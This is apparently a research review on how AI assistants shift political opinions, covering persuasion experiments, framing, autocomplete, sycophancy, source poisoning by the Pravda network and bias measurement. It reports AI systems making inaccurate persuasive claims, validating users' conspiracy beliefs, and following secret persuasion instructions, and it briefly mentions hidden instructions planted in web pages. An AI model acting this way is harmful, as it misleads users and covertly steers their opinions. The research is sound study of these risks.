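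But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When GPT-4o's March 2025 version was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same instructions lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. GPT-4o's March 2025 version was also much more persuasive than its August 2024 version, but about 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

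The researchers estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and personalisation. Such an assistant would shift people's opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average assistant in the experiments made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The user would hear nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, but also more than three times as many accurate claims, so it is hard to say whether they would end up better or worse informed.

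The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of the persuasion, not its cause. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up facts, its claims became slightly less accurate but it did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra persuasive value once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. One plausible explanation is that a model told to produce more and more evidence runs short of solid facts and adds claims that only sound right.

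If so, a developer could probably make a model more accurate without making it much less persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by almost 5 percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same. In the contest against human persuaders, some of the newer models were more accurate than the people they competed with, and others were far less accurate.

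Users are unlikely to notice when an assistant's claims are false. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up, and the answers were almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People felt that they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, and the two were about equally persuasive. The researchers also cite experiments in which AI talked people into conspiracy beliefs as well as out of them. True claims do not seem to have much advantage over false ones in a conversation of ten or fifteen minutes, at least on subjects where people cannot easily check a claim from their own experience.

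*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports randomised trials with a total of 2,858 participants. Talking to an AI about political issues increased participants' belief in true information and reduced their belief in misinformation, about as much as searching the web did.

### Voters in three elections

Elections are a harder test, because many voters have already made up their minds about the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk to an assistant that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the months before the 2024 presidential election. The researchers told the assistant to be respectful, keep to facts and adapt its case to what the participant cared about. Each conversation lasted three rounds of messages.

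Vargiu and Nai (2025), who also refereed the paper, report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that people moved about 2 to 3 points out of 100 towards the assistant's candidate. The shift was far smaller than in the British experiment, but it compares well with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. In Massachusetts, where about 500 people discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double figures. Most people probably had weaker opinions about psychedelics than about Trump.

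Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the United States, Harris's share was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris assistant than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The equivalent gap for Trump was 2.2 points. Before Canada's 2025 election, the gaps were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre. Before Poland's, they were 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. A comparison with a neutral conversation would give smaller gaps, because these are between two groups that assistants had pushed in opposite directions.

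The Canadian and Polish experiments also tested whether facts matter by instructing some assistants to avoid facts and evidence. A conversation with the pro-Poilievre assistant raised his vote share by 7.2 percentage points when the assistant used facts, but by only 2.5 points when it avoided them. Leaving out facts made no significant difference to the results for Carney or for either Polish candidate. A single choice between candidates is a coarse measure and may have missed real differences, but on this evidence, the case that assistants persuade mainly through information is weaker for elections than for arguments about policy.

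In Poland, removing personalisation also made no significant difference to how people said they would vote, but it weakened the pro-Trzaskowski assistant's effect on how likely his supporters said they were to vote at all.

Lin and colleagues also looked at which of 27 rhetorical strategies were most strongly associated with persuasion, and factual information was among the strongest predictors. In the published peer review file, which uses the paper's earlier title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee pointed out that this finding is only a correlation. Vargiu and Nai remarked in their own review that the models were polite and factual because the researchers had told them to be.

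Across the countries and models, assistants arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, though all had instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may contain more information about one side. Matching instructions also produced different behaviour on the two sides in the basic income experiment.

### When people know the assistant is taking sides

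The participants in these election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), but it still persuaded many of them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that, in earlier research, labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Disclosure may therefore not be enough to protect users.

A warning about bias seems to work better. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive to those who had first read a short message saying it was biased against their side. Because ChatGPT was trying to correct a mistake, the warning made the correction less effective. Politicians who call an assistant biased could therefore protect people if it is slanted, or make it harder to correct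 people's mistakes if it is accurate.

### Studies that found smaller effects or none

Some studies find no special advantage for dialogue or AI. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no clear gain from either dialogue or tailored arguments in a smaller American study. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that their result on dialogue contrasts sharply with those of recent smaller studies, and that researchers also disagree about personalisation.

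Sample size probably explains part of the disagreement. As a rule of thumb, a study needs about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 3-point advantage for dialogue takes about 700 people per group, and detecting a 0.43-point advantage for personalisation takes about 35,000. Researchers need fewer people if they adjust for initial ratings, but a study of a few thousand could easily miss a gain as small as the one from personalisation, so finding no gain would be consistent with the larger study's result.

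The results also depend on which models and types of conversation researchers test. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises a 2025 meta-analysis that pooled the results of seven studies from 2023 to 2025. On average, AI was about as persuasive as people, but the results varied enormously, mostly according to the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Much of the research that found AI only as persuasive as people therefore used older models or more restrictive formats. The slowed-down AI in the debating study was a recent model but also only equalled people, so the format seems to matter at least as much as the model's age.

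AI's advantage over older methods looks smaller once campaigns have to pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and about $100 by traditional methods.

### How long the changes last

In the British experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the American election experiment, about 34% remained after 41 days. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked 2,782 people for their opinions again between five and ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

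An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. However, about 85% of the AI's effect had disappeared. The remaining 1.9 points is an average, so a few people may have changed their minds for good, or many may have shifted very slightly.

These results each come from a single conversation, usually under 15 minutes long. The basic income field experiment lasted eight weeks, so it provides more evidence about repeated use.

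### From opinions to actions

People can change their minds without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants could get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

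After conversations averaging about seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than a control group in one experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in another. They also gave the organisation about 8 pence more on average. Signing a petition is easy, and the participants were already at their screens for a paid survey, so these results do not show that an assistant could raise attendance at a demonstration by a similar amount.

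The researchers found no evidence that the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was only 0.05. Across eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18, which could easily be due to chance. The instruction to give information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies got the most signatures, at 23.7 points.

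These correlations compare versions of the assistant, not individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. All eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes a correlation hard to find even if one exists. The safer conclusion is that a campaign cannot use a study of opinions to predict which assistant will be best at getting people to act.

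Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern before the American election, where the assistants changed opinions mainly among a candidate's opponents and made supporters say they were more likely to vote. Much of an assistant's effect on political action may therefore come from getting people to act on opinions they already hold.

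Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could persuade people to give money, alongside canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, so at least one kind of factual argument can prompt people to act. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

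## Slanted answers, suggested wording and agreement

People who ask an assistant for a summary, help with an email or feedback on an idea have no reason to expect persuasion. Their opinions can still shift because the assistant selects which facts to include, suggests wording, or agrees with what they already think. Measured effects range from slight to about as large as those of open argument, and people often don't notice them.

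### Framing and omission

Suppose the dockers of a small port went on strike in 1931. An assistant could summarise the strike in either of these ways:

In 1931, 4,000 dockers stopped work after their employers cut their pay by a tenth. The strikers kept milk and medicine moving, and within six days they had won back half of the cut.

> In 1931, a strike disrupted the port for six days. Food rotted on the quays, looters broke into two shops, and the dockers went back to work with half of a pay cut still in place.

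Every sentence in both summaries could be accurate. The first explains why the dockers stopped work but leaves out the looting, while the second includes the looting but barely mentions the cause. One calls the settlement a victory and the other calls it a defeat.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether differences of this kind change what readers think. They gave 1,912 Americans accounts of two real events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some people read text from Wikipedia, and others read one of three versions written by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to write as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions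 taken from survey data. All the versions were factually accurate.

Readers then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version | Average score | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations | Groups with a clear shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
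| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 more liberal | None taken separately |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 more liberal | Liberals, moderates and conservatives |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | 0.13 more conservative | Conservatives only |

The default version is the most interesting because nobody had asked GPT-4o to lean either way. Its effect was less than half that of an openly persuasive conversation in the basic income experiment (0.36 standard deviations), and it was too small to distinguish from chance within any one political group. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Daniel Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound if someone often uses chatbots for facts. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, since readers gave their opinions straight after reading. GPT-4o also tended to frame other, similar events in a liberal way, even when the researchers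 gave it simpler instructions.

It is unclear why the conservative version moved only conservatives. The liberal version moved conservatives about as far as it moved liberals, so the difference is hard to attribute to readers resisting accounts that contradict their politics. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's own lean and produced a less effective text.

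Framing can also change opinions in conversation. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots that gave the same accurate budget facts. The first stressed what the money could do for education and healthcare, the second appealed to values that favour higher defence spending, and the third was neutral. People who talked to either of the first two moved towards the position its framing favoured. But a third of the conservatives who talked to the first chatbot, and more than half of the liberals who talked to the second, became firmer in their original view.

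The evidence for this backfire is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because it comes partly from the researchers' reading of the conversations and about a third of the people they recruited never finished the study. If the backfire is real, framing that clashes with someone's values may be easier to notice in a conversation of six or more exchanges than in a short history summary.

An AI summary can turn a long, mixed account into a short, favourable one by leaving things out, even when nobody has a political or commercial motive. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study in which AI summaries of texts such as product reviews changed the sentiment of the original in 26.5% of cases, partly because the models left out nuances that came later in the text. In a test with 70 people, 84% of those who read the AI summaries said they would buy the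 product, compared with 52% of those who read the original reviews. The gap is a poor guide to the effect of a typical summary from a current assistant, because the researchers had picked reviews whose tone changed drastically, and most of their models were small and are now old.

### Suggested wording

Many email programs and word processors offer to finish the user's sentence. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those given an AI writing assistant biased for or against social media were twice as likely as the others to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

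An obvious alternative explanation for this result is that people found the arguments in the suggestions convincing. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and other researchers therefore ran two further experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them in detail.

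In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised tests in education. One group wrote without help. A second group saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read a plain list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, the people with autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote without help. The list had a smaller effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift.

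A half-point shift is similar to the effect of an openly persuasive conversation in the basic income experiment (0.49 points), although the topics and questions differed.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions. Some weeks later, each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that when someone writing about the first topic typed "In my view", the AI continued the sentence with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who wrote with the AI's suggestions again moved towards its position, while those who wrote without help did not.

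Psychologists have known for decades that getting people to write in favour of a position can make them more favourable to it. Dolan reports three possible explanations from Williams-Ceci. People may feel uncomfortable when what they wrote differs from what they think (cognitive dissonance), and change their opinion to match. They may infer their own opinion from what they wrote, as they would a stranger's. Or writing may bring one side's arguments to mind, making those the easiest to remember when they then answer a survey question.

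The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations, but one result counts against the simplest version of the first two. About 30% of the people with autocomplete in the first experiment accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. They can't have been adjusting their views to match sentences the AI had added to their essays. The suggestions may still have affected what they wrote themselves, or what came to mind. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because people chose whether to accept suggestions.

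Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the AI had influenced their thinking. Warnings didn't help, says Mor Naaman, who led the research team, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the AI was biased. Both groups' views shifted as much as those of people who weren't told.

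DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about ChatGPT worked better, perhaps because it described a bias against the readers' own side, which gave them a motive to resist. People may also find it easier to discount someone else's argument than an idea suggested to them halfway through writing their own sentence.

Naaman points out that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change the result of an election. But a half-point shift on an issue, measured minutes after writing about it, is much less than a changed vote. The researchers also biased the suggestions on purpose, so the experiments show what a company could do with autocomplete but don't show whether the tools in people's email programs are biased now. A company that did this deliberately would come very close to the hidden influence that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe, since most participants were unaware of the effect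 and a warning did not protect them.

### Why training on ratings produces agreement

An assistant can also affect users' opinions just by approving of them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines a common form of post-training in which people compare answers and say which they prefer. The developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices, then adjusts the assistant towards answers that the preference model scores highly.

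Suppose a user calls a congestion charge a money grab and asks what the assistant thinks. Raters compare two draft answers, one that agrees and one that points to traffic falling in cities that introduced a charge. If they prefer the agreeable draft 55% of the time, a preference model trained on their choices learns to score it slightly higher. Training then pushes the assistant towards the higher-scoring answer whenever the choice comes up, so it can end up agreeing much more than 55% of the time. Raters also judge an answer as soon as they read it, long before anyone could find out whether it served the user well.

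Ratings are probably not the only reason models tend to agree with users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests that a model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to support it, or may continue a conversation in the way that best fits what the user has already said. Developers also rely less on ratings than they used to, and often train models on examples generated from written principles.

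Sycophancy is widespread among AI models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In their experiments, which had 2,405 participants in total, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. The 2025 preprint of the same paper also reports that people became more convinced that they were in the right, trusted the AI's moral judgement more and were more likely to say they would use it again. A belief about who was in the right is a moral opinion, so this is direct evidence that an AI's agreement can strengthen a user's moral opinions.

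### Agreement and certainty

Batista and Griffiths used a number puzzle to study how agreement affects certainty. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, people guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that was meant to help, and the groups differed in how the AI chose it.

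| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| By its own default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

An AI with no special instructions had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People became surer of themselves and hardly ever found the rule. In a fifth group, whose AI was told to praise them, 11.8% found it. The AI's choice of examples therefore mattered more than praise, which doesn't seem to have been the problem on its own.

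A calculation shows how a reasonable person could be misled. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and a 40% chance that it is "any even numbers". The AI offers 8-10-12. If it had picked a sequence at random from those that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 might be ten times as likely under the first rule as under the second. The odds would go from 60:40 to 600:40, and the person should now be about 94% sure of the first rule. But the AI picked 8-10-12 because it fitted the person's guess, and would have done so under either rule. The example is therefore not evidence for either one, and the person should still be 60% sure.

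The person in this example goes wrong only by treating the AI's examples as a fair sample, not through vanity or stubbornness. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that if an assistant always draws its evidence from the user's current guess, users on average get no nearer to the truth, while each tends to become more certain. The same reasoning applies to a user who asks whether a congestion charge is a bad idea and gets five true facts against it.

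A number puzzle is very different from a political question, and people care much less about the answer. The random group's large drop in confidence may partly reflect confusion, since most of the group still failed. Its members were also more likely to leave before giving a final rating.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring result in a larger experiment. They gave 1,500 people a range of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. People said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an AI or didn't, and then decided. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had chatted with the AI than if they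 hadn't. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% had expected the AI to drive them further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann then instructed the AI to be even more sycophantic. This reduced the convergence, but it still did not push people significantly further apart than having no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn from the information in the answers and discount the flattery. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which fits this explanation because they have had more practice.

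The results of the two experiments can be reconciled because the AI gave users different amounts of opposing information. In the puzzle, agreement removed almost all the evidence against the user's guess. In the decisions, the AI favoured the user's side but still mentioned facts and arguments for the other side. An agreeable assistant is probably much less harmful if its answers include something the user did not already believe.

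The evidence on political opinions is more mixed. Rathje, Ye and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Batista and Griffiths cite the paper's finding that short conversations with sycophantic AI made attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard models in those experiments had no effect on political attitudes, while versions made explicitly sycophantic or challenging sometimes did. These accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that one chat with an ordinary, somewhat flattering assistant does little to make someone's politics more extreme, but that a company could build an assistant that has this effect.

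Slanted information seems to influence opinions more than agreement does. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, researchers varied the two separately in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters put candidates in order of preference. Information slanted for or against the system had a strong effect on opinions, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. Both had less effect on people who already knew something about ranked-choice voting.

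Researchers disagree about whether users want more flattery. Rathje, Ye and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic versions of chatbots, and Cheng and colleagues found the same. That preference would give companies a reason to supply them. But people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Since the standard one was already sycophantic, users may like about as much agreement as they now get. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer models are more sycophantic.

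### Agreement in real conversations

Experiments cannot show how agreement develops when people bring their own worries and talk for as long as they like. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower users, which they define as leaving them with less accurate beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not reflect their own values.

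About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Milder problems were more common. About 5% of conversations on society and culture, and about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle, had at least a moderate potential to disempower the user in some way.

Claude distorted reality most often by validating what the user already believed, and seldom by making things up. In some of the worst conversations, users described ordinary events, such as a technical fault or something a colleague did, as proof that people were conspiring against them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Users then built on each confirmation, so their beliefs usually became more elaborate. In other conversations, users asked Claude to judge partners, relatives or public figures, and it called them "toxic" or "narcissistic" based on only one side's account.

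In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. Most of these users expressed no regret. The true figure could be higher, because many people would never return to tell the assistant what they had done. But the researchers saw only single conversations and did not know what the users believed beforehand. Someone who already felt persecuted might have become just as convinced without Claude.

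Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with at least moderate disempowering potential more often than to conversations in general. To see whether training would correct for this, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose the best. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as those picked without the model, so it did little to reduce the problem, though it did not favor disempowering answers as strongly as users' ratings might suggest.

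### Slant by instruction and from outside

The leans described so far mostly arise without anyone ordering them. The best-known exception is from May 2025, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its maker, Elon Musk's company xAI, said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts in future.

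The change required no retraining and affected users at once. They noticed because the remarks were so out of place. If the new instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, many users would probably have assumed that Grok normally answered that way. Shu and colleagues mention that two months later, after another change to its instructions allowed "politically incorrect" claims, Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts. There is no good evidence on whether either episode changed anyone's opinions.

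Governments can also put pressure on developers. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that a US executive order of July 2025 aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government use but did not make clear how companies could comply. A developer that wants government contracts therefore has a reason to adjust its assistant to the administration's idea of balance.

People outside the company can try to change the sources instead. The largest known attempt is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian government claims in dozens of languages. It published several million articles in 2024 but has few human readers, so researchers suspected its articles were meant for AI models. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests.

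Later that year, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* and got a much lower figure. About 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site, mainly on subjects that reliable sources had barely covered. The difference probably comes largely from the questions, since NewsGuard asked about specific false stories that the network had spread. Planted sources seem to work best where an assistant can find little else. That limits a campaign's reach more on a broad subject like the war in Ukraine than on an invented scandal about a local official.

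A planted page can also contain hidden instructions for the assistant. Wise and colleagues designed their slanted chatbots with this kind of attack in mind. The chatbots shifted opinions on defence spending without stating anything false.

### How researchers measure slant

The simplest way to test an assistant for slant is to give it a political questionnaire, such as the Political Compass test. According to MediaPost, OpenAI objects that multiple-choice questions cover only a narrow part of how people use assistants. A model that ticks "strongly agree" may still write a balanced answer when someone asks for an explanation, and the reverse is also possible.

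Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which researchers ask a model for the same kind of help with two opposing positions, such as the Republican and Democratic positions on healthcare. An AI grader checks whether the two answers are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. The model scores badly if it gives one side three careful paragraphs and the other a few bullet points.

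On 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The scores are not fully comparable, because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without system prompts and the others ran with theirs. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95% and 96% for two newer Claude models. Grok's score came only four months after its antisemitic posts, so a good result applies to an assistant under one set of instructions, which the company can quickly change.

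This test can miss two of the problems described above. An assistant that argued for whatever each user believed could score well, because it would treat both sides alike. Anthropic partly covers this by separately counting how often a model acknowledges opposing views, which Opus 4.1 did in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Because the test compares answers to requests from two political sides, it could also miss a slant in the summary someone gets from a plain question, the kind of slant Shu and colleagues found.

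OpenAI built a different test, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The Decoder reports that it used around 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from liberal to neutral to conservative. A model graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased). Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* lists the five kinds of bias. One is amplifying the user's own stance, so this test does cover political sycophancy.

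OpenAI found 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. GPT-5 stayed close to objective on neutral prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, with more bias on strongly liberal prompts than on strongly conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show any political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics, so it is a poor guide to how ChatGPT answers political questions.

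Both companies tested their own products and used their own models as graders. Independent studies tend to find somewhat more slant. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews several and concludes that most larger models lean slightly to the left on average. The same model may still take a more right-wing position on immigration and a more left-wing one on reproductive rights. Answers can also depend on the language of the question. Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English.

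### Why "neutral" has no single benchmark

Measuring slant requires a neutral reference point, and each candidate has problems. Shu and colleagues used Wikipedia, so their experiment shows that GPT-4o's summaries made readers more liberal than Wikipedia's did. If Wikipedia's articles on the two events lean to the right, GPT-4o's summaries could be fairer.

Treating both sides equally works reasonably well for a question of values, such as whether it is fair to charge people for driving into a city. But if most of the evidence on a factual question, such as whether the charge reduces traffic, points one way, giving each answer the same space would misrepresent that evidence. Many political arguments contain both kinds of question, and people also disagree about which is which.

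The middle of public opinion is another possible standard, but it differs between countries and changes over time. An answer about gun ownership that sounds moderate in Texas could sound extreme in Japan. Anthropic's test deals mainly with American politics and gives every topic the same weight, regardless of how much voters care about it. An assistant could avoid taking sides by refusing to discuss politics, but both companies count unnecessary refusals as bias because they leave users without information they asked for.

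Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", and its graders sometimes disagreed about which answers were even-handed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. The AI graders were more consistent with each other but not necessarily more accurate, because models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.

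## How often ordinary use gives an assistant the chance to persuade

Survey experiments guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place, but outside a study, an assistant can change someone's opinion about immigration only if immigration comes up. Its influence on a population therefore depends on how often people have persuasive conversations with it, as well as on how much each one changes their opinions. Simon thinks persuading people is the "easy" part for an AI and getting their attention is harder. The basic income experiment tested this idea directly by measuring the effects of a persuasive conversation and of ordinary use in the same group of people.

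### Eight weeks of covert arguments

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them enrolled. To make a new assistant familiar to these participants, the researchers paid them to use it for four weeks for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. The assistant could search the web and talk aloud, and people who already used another assistant could bring over a document describing their preferences. Average trust in the new assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

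The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of basic income. If a user had no view, the researchers picked a side at random. The other 1,738 people used the same assistant without those instructions. At the end, 632 of these 1,738 had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, and everyone else in the study had the neutral chat about autumn. People in all three groups earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations.

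The secret instructions allowed only one or two sentences of argument when a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because it relates to many everyday subjects and partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it.

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see the assistant mention basic income, but after five weeks only about a third had. They therefore added a news story about the economy to the daily digest and suggested questions about economics to the home page for all three groups. The share rose to 60% by the end. Without these changes, reaching that share would have taken about 11 more weeks.

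| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect in points on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Effect on support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert arguments. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from roughly zero to 0.07 standard deviations, so the true effect could be negligible. Velez and colleagues also asked about basic income every week and found no sign that the effect of the covert arguments built up over time.

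### Why rarity does not explain the whole gap

The 0.034 is an average over the whole covert group, including people the arguments never reached. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on those the arguments did reach by dividing this average by the increase in exposure. Among people who answered the final survey, the secret instructions raised by 51 percentage points the share who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued the assigned side. This measure is stricter than the 60% above, which counts any mention of basic income.

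0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The calculation assumes that the instructions affected people's opinions only through those conversations. The result is less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, so the covert arguments were weak as well as rare. If a covert argument had worked as well as an open one, the average effect across the group would have been about 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 standard deviations, five times what the researchers found.

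Their length is one likely reason, since 54 words leave little room for the factual claims that seem to make assistants persuasive. The arguments may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the last 24 hours, the covert group had shifted by 0.099 standard deviations, compared with 0.059 among those with an opening in the last seven days. But who had a recent opening depended on how people used the assistant, so this difference is only weak evidence of fading.

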